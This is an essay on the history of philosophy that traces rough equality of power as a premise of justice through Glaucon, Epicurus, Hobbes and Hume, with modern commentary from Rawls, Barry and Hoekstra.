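# Approximate equality of human power as a premise of justice, from Hobbes to Hart and Rawls

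## What rough equality of power means and what it is asked to prove

Approximate equality of power, or rough equality, is the claim that no individual is strong enough to dominate the others alone for long. Several theories of justice start from it. In these theories, people accept rules against killing, theft and fraud because nobody is strong enough to do without the forbearance of the rest. Each person refrains from harming the others on condition that they do the same, which is called mutual forbearance. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, based the premise on the observation that the weakest person can kill the strongest. David Hume, in the eighteenth, held that people would owe no justice to a rational species too weak to resist them. In the twentieth, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls included the premise in their theories.

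In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) imagined people meeting to judge their common institutions, and supposed them equal enough in power and ability that "in normal circumstances none is able to dominate the others". He granted that this might seem too vague, but saw no need to make it more exact for his argument. He also let the word "person" stand for nations, business firms or churches as well as human beings, so the condition may hold among a country's citizens but not between that country and its neighbours.

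Rough equality is a claim about power, and it could turn out to be false. It differs from equality of moral worth, since a newborn child may matter as much as any adult and has no power at all. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, an essay on the British political philosopher Brian Barry, lists the fundamental moral equality of human beings as the first of three premises on which Barry builds, and that premise doesn't require anyone to be strong. Rough equality also differs from equality of possessions, since a rich man and a poor man may each be able to burn down the other's house. Hume saw no inconsistency between equal power and unequal possessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* records that he dismissed equality as a principle for allotting property.

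### Three facts under one name

Even as a claim about power, "rough equality" can refer to at least three facts. A weaker person can seriously injure anyone, however strong (vulnerability). People who are individually weak can join forces against someone strong (combination). Everyone needs something that other people supply (dependence).

In a hypothetical valley, twenty farmers live near a man who has a stone tower and the only gun. He is vulnerable because a farmer could get in and kill him while he sleeps. But the farmers cannot combine against him, because they live far apart and he shoots the first one to call a meeting. If he grows his own food, he does not depend on them. If he instead had armour that no knife could pierce and lived on the farmers' grain, all twenty together could not hurt him, but he would go hungry if they stopped ploughing.

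The difference matters because the three facts protect the weak in different ways, and each protection has gaps. Vulnerability gives even a lone farmer a threat, though the farmer may die carrying it out. Combination requires trust and a means of communication, and it protects only the people the group lets in. Nineteen farmers can gang up on the twentieth more easily than on the man in the tower. Combination is also compatible with very great inequality between individuals, since the farmers need to combine only because each is so much weaker than the man with the gun. Dependence works best where the strong need willing help rather than something they can seize, such as grain. The man in the tower also needs farmers in general, not any particular one, so dependence does little to protect a farmer he decides to make an example of.

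### Four claims the premise may support

Philosophers have drawn four separate conclusions from rough equality, often within a single argument.

The explanation claim is that rough equality explains why rules of justice exist: people made them, or drifted into them, because nobody could safely do without them. The motive claim is that rough equality gives each person a reason to keep the rules, because of what others will do if they don't. The scope claim is that it determines who is owed justice, so that people owe it only to beings whose forbearance they need. The terms claim is that relative strength shapes the content of the rules. *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of Barry's work in the London Review of Books, explains that when parties bargain from unequal positions, the weak settle for less because they fear the strong will refuse to bargain at all.

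The explanation claim can be true while the scope claim is false. Suppose that the law against assault in some town began as a truce among armed heads of households who feared one another. The law now also protects infants, whom nobody fears, and a man who beats an infant cannot defend himself by saying that infants took no part in the truce. To get from the explanation claim to the scope claim, a theorist needs a further premise, that a rule binds people only towards those whose power gave them cause to make it. That premise is moral or conceptual, and historical evidence cannot establish it.

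Limited human generosity is a standard explanation of why people need justice, but Estlund (2016) argues in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* that justice might still apply among morally flawless people. His argument concerns goodness rather than strength, so it does not refute the scope claim, but it makes the inference from the origin of justice to its scope look less automatic.

The scope claim greatly affects who is owed justice, as the range of views in Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* shows. On the most restrictive view, people owe justice only to rational agents with whom they interact to mutual benefit. This excludes children, many animals, people far away in space or time, and perhaps some people with severe physical disabilities. Vallentyne calls this view rather radical. Broader views do not make strength a condition, and extend justice either to everyone with whom one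 interacts in some suitable sense, such as fellow citizens, or to every being with the right psychological make-up, whether that means rational agency or only the capacity to feel.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Rough equality of power is usually listed among the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice are said to be possible and needed. Other conditions include moderate scarcity, since people with unlimited goods would have no reason to divide them, and limited generosity. Theorists who add rough equality argue that without it, the stronger could decline to cooperate.

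What the list proves depends on the kind of theory it belongs to. In *Theories of Justice*, Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage, in which the rules are terms that each party does better by keeping than by having no agreement, from justice as impartiality, in which the rules are those defensible to everyone affected, whatever their power. Barry favoured impartiality. In the version that Cross describes, people who know their own talents and position, and who want rules the others could also accept, look for rules that none of them could reasonably reject. Someone who believes in impartiality can accept the explanation claim as history and still deny that power has any bearing on scope or terms, which is much harder for someone who believes in mutual advantage to deny.

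Barry's main complaint against justice as mutual advantage concerns cases where people are not roughly equal in power. As Lister (2010) reports it in *Justice and Reciprocity*, a large imbalance of power makes domination a workable alternative to cooperation, and requiring that everyone gain from cooperating then permits rules that seem deeply unjust. The complaint relies on our confidence that those rules are unjust, and a determined follower of Hobbes could answer that this confidence is a habit formed among equals. But that answer concedes that a sufficiently strong party cannot treat a weak one unjustly, which is close to what most people would give as an example of a false theory of justice.

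Lister also points to a position between the two, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard attributed to Rawls. On this view, people treat well those who treat them well, on principle rather than as a strategy. Strength then matters less, although Barry objected that the view may still exclude anyone unable to return a benefit.

Another doubt is whether mutual advantage needs rough equality at all. Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, uses an illustration from John Stuart Mill to argue that rules of restraint about who is entitled to what can benefit all parties even when their power is very unequal. In the valley, for example, if the armoured man promises to take only a tenth of the harvest, the farmers will plant more, and he may end up with more grain than he could get by plunder. Both sides gain from his restraint, but he picks the fraction, and he will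 pick the one that suits him best. On this reasoning, rough equality is not necessary for there to be rules, but it may still be necessary for the rules to be any good for the weak.

### Glaucon's compact and the ring of Gyges

Rawls traced the idea of justice as a pact between roughly equal egoists back at least to the Sophists, the professional teachers of fifth-century Greece. He thought its best-known statement was perhaps Glaucon's speech in Book II of Plato's *Republic*, though he doubted that Plato reported the Sophists fairly and suspected that he somewhat exaggerated their egoism. In the dialogue, Socrates has just out-argued Thrasymachus, a defender of injustice. Glaucon, Plato's brother, thinks Thrasymachus gave up too soon and takes over the case. He says he does not believe it but wants to hear it answered properly.

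In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents the argument that doing wrong is good for the doer and suffering it is bad, but the bad of suffering wrong exceeds the good of doing it. After experiencing both, people who cannot do wrong without suffering it conclude that they would benefit from an agreement neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Law begins with that agreement, and people call what the law commands just. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best condition, which is to wrong others with impunity, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong without the power to take revenge. A man with real power to do wrong would never make such an agreement, since it would be madness for him.

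Simple arithmetic, which is not in Plato, shows how much equality this requires. Let *g* be what a person gains by wronging others when there is no compact, *h* the harm of suffering wrong, and *p* the chance of suffering it. The person can expect *g* − *ph* without a compact and zero with one that everybody keeps, so the compact is better when *p* is greater than *g*/*h*. Glaucon assumes that *h* is larger than *g*, which puts the threshold below 1, so people of quite different strength may all have reason to join. If the harm is four times the gain, anyone who faces more than a one-in-four chance of suffering wrong does better to join, while someone strong enough to push the chance below one in four does better to stay out. The argument therefore requires only that everyone be exposed enough to wrong, and equality is the simplest way to meet that condition.

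Of the three facts, Glaucon relies on vulnerability. He does not mention anyone's need for anyone else's labour, and he does not dwell on combination, which is central to a related view that Plato elsewhere attributes to Callicles. Paul Shorey, in the notes to his translation of Plato, describes that view as one on which conventional justice is an agreement of the weak to hold the strong in awe. In Glaucon's story, the strong man stays outside the compact and carries on as before. But if Callicles is right about what the weak are doing, they have made the compact against the strong man, and refusing to join does not protect him from it.

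Glaucon then argues that people who practise justice do so unwillingly. To see this, he says, we should give a just man and an unjust man the power to do as they please and watch what each does. He tells of an ancestor of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who climbed into a chasm opened by an earthquake and took a gold ring from a corpse. Turning the ring's setting inwards made him invisible, and turning it out again made him reappear. He got himself sent to court as a messenger, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the throne. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon says, they would behave the same way. People would think anyone who refused to use the ring for injustice a fool, but they would praise him to one another's faces because each fears suffering injustice.

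The ring gives the shepherd impunity but leaves much else unchanged. His body is no tougher, and he still needs an accomplice. He has lost the reason to behave that fear of others gave him, so the story bears on the motive claim. It does not support the scope claim and may count against it. If people owed justice only to those who could punish them, the shepherd would owe the king nothing once he had the ring, and the murder would not be unjust. Yet Glaucon calls such conduct injustice, and he uses the same word for what people do to each other before any compact exists.

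The story also bears on a modern dispute. Barry argued that mutual advantage is unstable because self-interested people will look for ways to break their agreements undetected. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who defended mutual advantage, replied, in Cross's summary, that people do best in the long run if others think them trustworthy, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be so. This may well be true in ordinary life, where neighbours watch and gossip, but it fails for the owner of the ring, who can steal unseen and keep a good reputation. Another critic, Jonathan Wolff, pointed out that cheating threatens an agreement only if enough people do it, which is a matter of fact that philosophy cannot settle in advance. One ring would not bring down the laws of Lydia, but its owner would still have no self-interested reason to obey them.

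### Epicurus on creatures that cannot make compacts

Epicurus, who taught in Athens about two generations after Plato, accepted the compact but tried to do without the cynicism. In the thirty-first of the short sayings in his *Principal Doctrines*, he describes natural justice as an expression of usefulness, meant to stop people from harming one another or suffering harm. In a newer translation, Peter Saint-Andre translates this as "a covenant for mutual benefit" and notes that the Greek word could mean a treaty between two cities to protect their trade. In the thirty-third doctrine, Epicurus adds that there never was an absolute justice, only agreements that people made in particular places at particular times.

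Between these, Epicurus writes in *Principal Doctrines* that animals that cannot make covenants with one another not to inflict or suffer harm are without either justice or injustice, and that the same goes for tribes that "either could not or would not" make them. His test is agreement rather than strength. A lion remains outside justice even though it can kill a man, while a frail old man who can give and keep his word may come within it. Power matters indirectly, through the words "would not", because a tribe so strong that it sees no point in a covenant is in the same position as one that cannot understand what a covenant is. Epicurus is discussing covenants among the animals themselves here, not what people may do to animals, so it takes a further step to conclude that people owe them nothing.

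Epicurus answers the ring in the next two doctrines. He argues that injustice is bad only because it brings the fear of being found out by those whose job is to punish it. Nobody who secretly breaks the compact can be confident of escaping, even after getting away with it ten thousand times, because the risk lasts until death. This gives people without such a ring a real reason to keep the compact, but the reason is purely psychological, and it weakens as the chance of detection falls or as the offender learns not to worry. Epicurus's argument gives no reason to keep the compact to an agent who knows that it cannot be discovered, or that nobody could punish it if it were.

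Epicurus differed from Glaucon on what people want from safety. Glaucon's strong man uses his security to take what he likes, whereas Epicurus says in the last of the doctrines that those best able to protect themselves against their neighbours lived most pleasantly together and enjoyed the fullest intimacy. If he is right, a person who no longer needs the forbearance of others may still want their friendship, which force cannot secure.

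## Hobbes: the weakest person can kill the strongest

Epicurus thought that people who were safe from their neighbours could enjoy their company. Thomas Hobbes thought that where no government keeps everyone in awe, nobody is safe from their neighbours or takes much pleasure in their company. He wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in exile in Paris, during the English Civil War and its aftermath, to persuade readers to obey a single, undivided authority, the sovereign. He argued for this by describing life without one, starting from people's rough equality.

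### From equal ability to war

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes grants that some men are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he argues that the difference is never great enough for the stronger man to claim a benefit that a weaker one may not claim as well. Even a very weak person can kill a very strong one, whether by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others" who face the same danger. A weak person can manage secret machination alone, for example by poison or a knife attack at night, because the strong man is still vulnerable, but confederacy requires allies. The clergyman William Lucy complained in 1657 that on this reasoning a fly could compete with a man, since a fly with enough company can do anything. In a chapter of Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013), the historian of political thought Kinch Hoekstra makes the serious point behind Lucy's joke, which is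 that if the weak need allies to match the strong, they are not equal as individuals.

Hobbes claims that people are even more equal in mind than in strength. He sets aside science, meaning skill in reasoning from general rules, because few people have it. Everyone else relies on prudence, which he says is only experience, and people who spend equal time on the same things gain it equally. He says that readers who find this incredible are probably vain about their own wisdom, as nearly everyone is. He then treats this vanity as evidence of equality, since there is no better sign that something is equally distributed than that everyone is content with his share. The argument is funny but weak. Hoekstra observes that many people think themselves unusually attractive, and it does not follow that they are all equally good-looking. The argument from experience is better, but it implies that the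 old are more prudent than the young, and Hobbes says elsewhere that quick minds gain more experience in the same time.

Hobbes argues that people who are equal in ability have equal hope of getting what they want. Two men who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty, and the invaders then face the same danger from others. Hobbes calls this cause of quarrel competition. It leads to diffidence, an old word for distrust. The most reasonable defence is to strike first and keep mastering others until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, so even those who would be content with little must expand their power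 to survive. The third cause of quarrel is glory. Everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and where no power keeps the peace, people will kill over a word or a smile.

The outcome is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes defines war as a known readiness to fight, just as foul weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms, trades or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reminds readers who doubt this that they lock their chests against their own children and servants, even in a country with laws and armed officers. His examples of this condition in practice are civil wars, the peoples of America as he imagined them, and kings, who watch one another across their frontiers like gladiators.

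The three causes support one another. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, notes that earlier writers tended to see people as basically greedy, timid or proud, and that Hobbes could show that conflict follows from any of these views. A mixed population would fight even sooner, because the timid have more to fear when some of their neighbours are greedy or proud.

### Which steps need equality

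Most of the steps in Hobbes's argument from equality to war do not require equality, although the chapter's marginal headings trace diffidence to equality and war to diffidence. People can have equal hope without equal ability, since they go after what they want whether or not they are likely to get it. A weak man who overrates himself will fight for a field as readily as a strong one. Distrust requires only vulnerability, because a person has reason to strike first against anyone who could hurt him, including someone much weaker. Glory does not require even vulnerability, because a man may resent an insult from someone who is no danger to him.

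Equality seems more necessary when Hobbes explains why the war does not end with the strongest in charge. In chapter 14 he claims that without peace no one can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". Hoekstra tests this with two unequal fighters, Alpha and Gamma. When they fight to the death, Alpha has a 1 in 10 chance of dying and Gamma a 9 in 10 chance. If everyone else is about as strong as Gamma and Alpha has one such fight a day, his chance of surviving *n* fights is 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the seventh fight. If his chance of dying in each fight is only 1 in 100, his chance of survival falls below one half at the sixty-ninth. Superior strength gives Alpha more time, but he is not safe unless his risk in each fight is close to zero or he seldom has to fight.

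So Alpha and Gamma, who are nowhere near equal, both have reason to prefer government to a life of such fights. Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's case for government rests on this shared preference. The case requires that everyone be vulnerable, though not equally, and that no natural inequalities be at once overwhelming, widespread and obvious.

The arithmetic assumes that Alpha's risk stays the same from one fight to the next, but Hobbes gives reasons to doubt this. He says that a reputation for power is itself a kind of power, because it attracts people who need protection. After three victories Alpha may have followers, and after ten he may not have to fight at all. James Tyrrell, a later critic, added that the strong can form alliances as well as the weak, which increases the inequality. Hobbes accepted much of this. He thought that many states began when a conqueror spared the defeated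 in return for their obedience, and that this is as good a foundation as an agreement among equals. His account of why people need a ruler therefore holds even when people are quite unequal. But if some people can win and make their victories last, it is not obvious why they should offer anyone else equal terms.

### The laws of nature and the duty to acknowledge equals

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes a right, which is a liberty to do or not do something, from a law, which requires one or the other. The right of nature is each person's liberty to use his own power as he sees fit to preserve his life. In a state of war anything might help with that, so everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". A law of nature is a general rule, which people discover by reason, against doing what would destroy their own lives. The fundamental law is to seek peace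 where there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. From it Hobbes derives a law of mutual forbearance, which requires a person to give up his right to all things when others are willing to do so too, since giving it up alone would make him prey. He should then keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself.

Hobbes introduces justice in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, with the law that people should perform their covenants. Injustice is "the not performance of covenant" and nothing else, so nobody can act unjustly towards a person with whom he has no covenant, however much harm he does. In Hobbes's example, a master orders his servant to pay money to a stranger. If the servant keeps the money, the stranger suffers the damage, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he had promised to obey. Hobbes adds that promises resting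 on mutual trust are void as long as either side has reason to fear that the other will not perform. There is therefore no injustice until some power can punish people by more than they would gain from breaking their word.

Like Epicurus, Hobbes ties the scope of justice to agreement, but he says more about the terms of that agreement. His eighth law of nature forbids people to show hatred or contempt by word, gesture or expression, since most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. The ninth requires "that every man acknowledge another for his equal by nature", and Hobbes calls breaking it pride. The tenth follows from the ninth and forbids anyone making peace to insist on keeping a right, such as the right to govern his own body or to move from place to place, that he would not let everyone else keep.

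In his ninth law of nature, Hobbes rejects Aristotle's view that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. He replies that hardly anyone is so foolish that he would not rather govern himself, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight people who doubt their own wisdom. He argues that people should acknowledge their equality if nature has made them equal, and should admit equality even if it has not, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

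The second half of this argument makes it almost irrelevant whether people really are equal in ability, but it works only if their refusal to make peace can hurt the other side. The twenty farmers in the valley may think themselves the armoured man's equals and refuse any terms but equal ones, but if he does not need their grain, he can ignore them. Hobbes has replaced equal strength with a belief in equality, which gives others a reason to acknowledge that equality only if the people who hold it are strong enough to make trouble.

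### A fact about people or a rule for keeping peace

Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes meant natural equality as a factual claim. The American philosophers Jean Hampton and Gregory Kavka, who each published a book in 1986 using game theory to reconstruct his argument, thought he did. On their reading, he assumes that people's powers are close enough that nobody can count on dominating the rest, and this is one of the conditions from which he predicts war.

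Hoekstra, by contrast, argues that Hobbes wanted people to acknowledge one another as equals whether or not they are. Hobbes names four natural powers, strength, experience, reason and passion, and his books contain plenty of evidence that he thought people unequal in all of them. François Peleau, a young French admirer, objected in a 1656 letter that people are not equal in these powers, and that the sick, the foolish and the very timid are plainly not the equals of everyone else. In *The Elements of Law*, an earlier work, Hobbes starts from how easily the weaker can destroy the stronger, and concludes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality", not that they are equal. In the later Latin version of *Leviathan*, he dropped two flat statements that all men are equal. According to Hoekstra, Hobbes's main worry was pride, because people who claim natural superiority provoke those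 they look down on to fight. Acknowledging someone as an equal means treating him in a certain way. Hobbes's Latin word for it, *agnoscere*, was also the Roman legal term for accepting a child as one's own, which a man could do for a boy who was not his natural son.

*Hobbes on Equality*, however, argues that Hobbes believed in natural equality as well as finding it useful. The paper compares him with the leading royalist writers of his day and finds his remarks strikingly egalitarian beside theirs. Hoekstra himself shows that Roman lawyers, Church Fathers and Jesuits had already called people equal by nature, usually while defending some form of subordination. In the 1640s the Levellers, a radical movement in the English Civil War, used the same doctrine to attack inherited rank.

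The dispute is partly about what Hobbes meant by "equal". In *De Cive* (1642), his earlier Latin treatise on the citizen, he writes that people are equals if they can do equal things to one another, and that those who can do the greatest thing, which is to kill, can do equal things. By that definition people are in fact equal, but only in the sense that they are vulnerable to one another. Tyrrell thought the definition absurd. He pointed out that a pope had once choked to death on a fly in his drink, and argued that if the fly had done it on purpose, Hobbes's definition would make the fly and the pope equals by nature.

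The two readings have different implications if some people are much more able than the rest. Suppose a reliable test showed that one person in ten was far cleverer and stronger than the others. This would weaken Hobbes's argument if equality is a factual premise, but not if it is a rule for keeping peace, so long as the other nine in ten resent inferior treatment and can do something about it. Hoekstra's reading makes better sense of the conditional argument in chapter 15, which would be pointless if Hobbes had thought the factual claim secure. But the rule still depends on the strong being vulnerable, because Hobbes gives them no reason to acknowledge as equals people who could never endanger them.

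### The reply to the Foole

Even people who have agreed on equal terms may later find that they would gain by breaking the agreement. Hobbes gives this thought to a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, traces him to the psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when the gain is large enough to let a man ignore "the power of other men". The Foole's favourite example is seizing a kingdom.

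Hobbes's question covers only agreements where the other party has already performed, or where some power exists to enforce them. He excludes promises where neither side has any security, since he thinks those are void. To take an invented case, suppose two men agree to harvest each other's fields, and the first field has been harvested. Is it against reason for its owner to stay at home instead of harvesting the other man's field?

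Hobbes argues that it is reasonable to keep covenants. Breaking one can be expected to ruin a person, which makes it unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well. In a state of war, nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without confederates, and each member of a confederacy expects the same defence from it as the others do. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, can expect no protection beyond his own power. A group will accept or keep him only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes also considers rebellion unreasonable, because a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, and if he does win, he teaches others to overthrow him by the same means.

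Hobbes's reply is weak where it says that a man who breaks a covenant "declares" something by doing so, because a man who breaks one in secret declares nothing. Let *b* be what he gains by cheating, *d* the chance that his confederates find out, and *L* what he loses if they throw him out. Cheating is to his advantage when *b* is greater than *dL*. Hobbes assumes *L* is enormous, since a man alone in a state of war will soon be dead, so even a small chance of discovery outweighs an ordinary gain. Kavka defended the reply by evaluating policies instead of single acts. He argued that nobody can reliably tell when cheating is safe, so a person who cares only for himself does better with a settled rule of keeping his word. This argument is persuasive when applied to people who misjudge their chances and have a great deal to lose.

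Hobbes's reply is much less persuasive for an agent who needs no confederates. For such an agent *L* is zero, so any cheating that brings a gain is worthwhile, whether as a single act or as a policy. The reply assumes as fact that no man can defend himself without help, which is false of this agent. This premise is about dependence as well as vulnerability. Someone whom others could kill, but who did not need their help to defend himself, would have reason to fear their revenge but not expulsion.

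Hobbes also says that the laws of nature always require people to want peace, but require them to act on that wish only when others will do the same. Someone who breaks these laws when he is assured that others will keep them towards him is seeking war, and therefore his own destruction. That argument also fails if war could not destroy him. Suppose he made a covenant while he was weak, the other side performed, and he has since grown too strong for anyone to punish. Breaking the covenant is still unjust by Hobbes's definition, at least if a power to enforce it existed when he made it. But Hobbes holds that justice is a rule of reason, by which he means a rule for preserving oneself, and keeping this covenant would do nothing to preserve the man. Hobbes can therefore call the breach unjust, but he cannot explain why the man should not commit it.

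Hobbes mentions one motive that does not depend on weakness. Some people have "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage" and scorn to owe their comfort to fraud or a broken promise. He says this courage gives human actions "the relish of justice". A very strong agent might have it, but Hobbes thought it rare and based none of his argument on it.

### Irresistible power and the right to rule

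In chapter 15 of *De Cive*, Hobbes considers a being that needs nobody's forbearance, namely God, and derives God's right to rule from power alone. He argues that by nature everyone had a right to rule over everyone else. People gave up that right only because they feared one another, since they were equal enough in strength that exercising it meant a war that threatened to destroy them all. If one man had been so powerful that all the others together could not have resisted him, he would have had no reason to give up the right and would still have it. The same holds for anyone whose power is irresistible, and therefore for God.

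A man has irresistible power only if no confederacy could defeat him, since confederacy is the weak person's last resource in chapter 13. A man who could beat any other in single combat, or even twenty at once, would not have irresistible power if a hundred could bring him down.

Hobbes repeats the argument in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, and insists that God's right does not come from having created people, as if they owed him obedience out of gratitude. In both books he cites Job, who suffered terribly and had done nothing to deserve it. When Job complained, God appealed to his own power by asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes adds that God could justly have made people sick and mortal even if they had never sinned, just as he afflicts animals, which cannot sin.

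If God's right comes from his power, people are obliged to obey him because they are weak. Hobbes knew that this would seem harsh, and in a note to *De Cive* he asks the reader to imagine two omnipotent beings and say which would have to obey the other. Neither would, so he concludes that human beings are subject to God because they are not omnipotent. The obligation works through hope and fear, because a person who has no hope of resisting has to yield.

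John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, argued with Hobbes about free will in Paris in 1645, and the two continued the quarrel in print. Hobbes wrote there that irresistible power justifies all actions, whoever has it, and so did not restrict the principle to God. Bramhall replied that justice is the measure of power, not the reverse. He argued that what God does is right because God's will agrees with his own goodness, so a being with the same power and no goodness would be a tyrant.

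Hobbes could answer that he is claiming less than Bramhall thinks. By a right he means only the absence of an obligation, so God has a right to afflict Job if no covenant forbids it. That seems true, since God had no need to make a covenant. But this defence weakens Hobbes's claim that the weak have an obligation to obey a being they cannot resist. If the strong being's right is only a liberty, the weak would be imprudent to resist, but it does not follow that they would be doing wrong. Their obligation would also end as soon as they found a way to win. Hobbes wants an obligation that is more than the expectation of losing, and weakness alone does not supply one. Bramhall can explain why Job should obey a good God. His explanation gives Job no reason to obey a powerful being that is not good, and most readers would count that in its favour.

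On Hobbes's account, justice would still exist among the subjects of an irresistible ruler. The laws that God gives through natural reason are the same laws of nature as before, including equity, justice and mercy, and people owe these to one another, though the ruler is exempt. Hobbes says that a man of irresistible power might have ruled and defended the others "according to his own discretion", and on this argument they would have no grounds for complaint if he used that discretion against them.

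### The sovereign's borrowed strength

A human sovereign is not such a being, though he can look like one. Hobbes writes that subjects in the sovereign's presence are like stars in the presence of the sun, and that nothing he does to a subject can properly count as injustice. But the sovereign is by nature no stronger than anyone else. As Hoekstra puts it, the king's footman may poison him, his chambermaid may stab him in his sleep, or the two together may overpower him.

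A king's superiority consists of powers he has acquired. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes a list from *The Elements of Law*: riches, places of authority, friendship or favour, and good fortune. All but perhaps the last depend on how other people behave. A king commands battalions only because the soldiers obey him, and they obey partly because each expects the others to. His right also differs from God's because it comes from a pact. In another chapter of Lloyd's collection, Claire Finkelstein stresses that Hobbes defines law as the command of someone whom the subjects were already obliged to obey. They acquired that obligation by agreeing with one another, not because the sovereign could force them.

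Subjects also keep the right to resist a person who comes to kill them. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that nobody can give up this right, because nobody could expect any good from doing so. In chapter 21 he adds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign is able to protect them. Hampton argued that these concessions undo the absolute authority that Hobbes wanted. If each subject may judge when his life is in danger, the sovereign's power lasts only as long as enough subjects choose to obey, which makes him more like an agent they can dismiss than a master. Hobbes would have rejected that description, but he acknowledged much of the danger. He lists rebellion as the natural punishment for princes who govern negligently, as disease is for intemperance.

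A sovereign therefore has a selfish reason to treat his subjects tolerably well, because he needs their obedience and they can withdraw it. This holds even though Hobbes denies that a sovereign can do his subjects an injustice. Parliament had beheaded Charles I in 1649, two years before *Leviathan* appeared.

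## Hume: a rational species too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines rational beings too weak to resist the people they live among. He argues that people would owe these beings kindness but not justice. Hume uses the case to support his claim that public utility, or usefulness to society, is the sole origin of justice, by which he mostly means respect for property. He thinks kindness would please us whatever rules we lived under, but that we value respect for property only because society needs it.

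### Changing one condition at a time

Hume imagines human life with only one feature changed and asks whether rules of property would still do any good. If they would not, he concludes that nobody would be obliged to follow them.

Hume first imagines that nature gave everyone more than they could want without any work. Nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, since a person who lost something could easily take another just as good. People already treat air this way, and also land in large, fertile countries with few inhabitants. He then imagines that goods are scarce but everyone is perfectly generous. Each person would care about his neighbours' interests as much as his own, so promises and boundary stones would have no purpose. Hume thinks close families come near to this. He adds that religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold all goods in common, until their selfishness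 returned and they went back to separate property.

He also considers the opposite extremes. When a society is so short of necessities that no amount of thrift can save most of its members, people may do what they must to survive, just as a shipwrecked man may grab whatever will keep him afloat, regardless of who owns it. A virtuous man who falls among lawless ruffians may seize any sword or shield he can, because his respect for property no longer protects him or anyone else. Hume thinks justice also lapses between two sides at war, and the laws of war replace it for as long as they are useful. A civilized nation need not observe even those laws against an enemy who ignores them.

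Ordinary life falls between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness. They get little from nature without work, but a good deal by working. Rawls, who popularised the phrase "circumstances of justice", said his own account of them largely followed Hume's.

In a land of plenty or a community of saints, an observer who cared equally about everyone would see no point in rules of property. In a bad enough famine, the observer would not want people to die to uphold them. The ruffians are a little different, since they would all gain from rules if they all kept them. Hume's next case differs much more, because the rules would be very useful to one side and useless to the other.

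### The creatures who cannot resist

Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so inferior in strength of body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would necessarily bind us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us. They could have no right or property against us, and would have to hand over whatever we wanted at once. Hume calls this arrangement absolute command on one side and servile obedience on the other, rather than society, which "supposes a degree of equality". He concludes that rules of justice would be useless here, since exercising such secure power never causes any inconvenience.

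The creatures are rational, so they might well pass Epicurus's test of being able to make a covenant, but nobody would have a selfish reason to make one with them. They cannot fight their masters openly, poison them or join forces to overpower them. Presumably they cannot stop work either, since a strike is a kind of resistance. The twenty farmers are therefore not creatures of this kind, because they could let the armoured man go hungry even though they could not hurt him.

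This makes the condition much less demanding than rough equality. Hume's conclusion concerns only beings with no power at all. A group with a tenth of its neighbours' strength could still do them some harm, such as burning down a barn. Hume does not say whether the neighbours would owe such a group justice, and "a degree of equality" might be a small degree. Anyone who cites him for the view that justice requires people to be nearly equal in power has to supply the argument for all the cases between no power and nearly equal power.

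The argument also depends on what "useless" means. Rules of property would be extremely useful to the creatures, who could then keep their food and shelter. When Hume says that power over them causes no inconvenience, he must mean no inconvenience to the people who have it. He could reply that public utility means usefulness to society, which does not include the creatures. But he excludes them because we simply command and they obey, and that is our situation when no rules of justice restrain us, so the argument may be circular. Hume does establish that the strong would have no selfish reason to make or keep such rules, which supports the explanation claim and the motive claim. To reach the scope claim, he needs a further premise about whose interests count as the public's.

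### What gentle usage would protect

Suppose one of Hume's creatures has stored nuts for the winter in a dry cave. The laws of humanity forbid a man to beat the creature for fun, and presumably to let it starve. They do not obviously forbid him to take the nuts if he feeds it something else, or to take the cave if he finds it another tolerable place to sleep. Even if he had promised to leave the nuts alone, he could change his mind without injustice. Taking them might be unkind, but it would not be theft, because the creature has no property rights against him.

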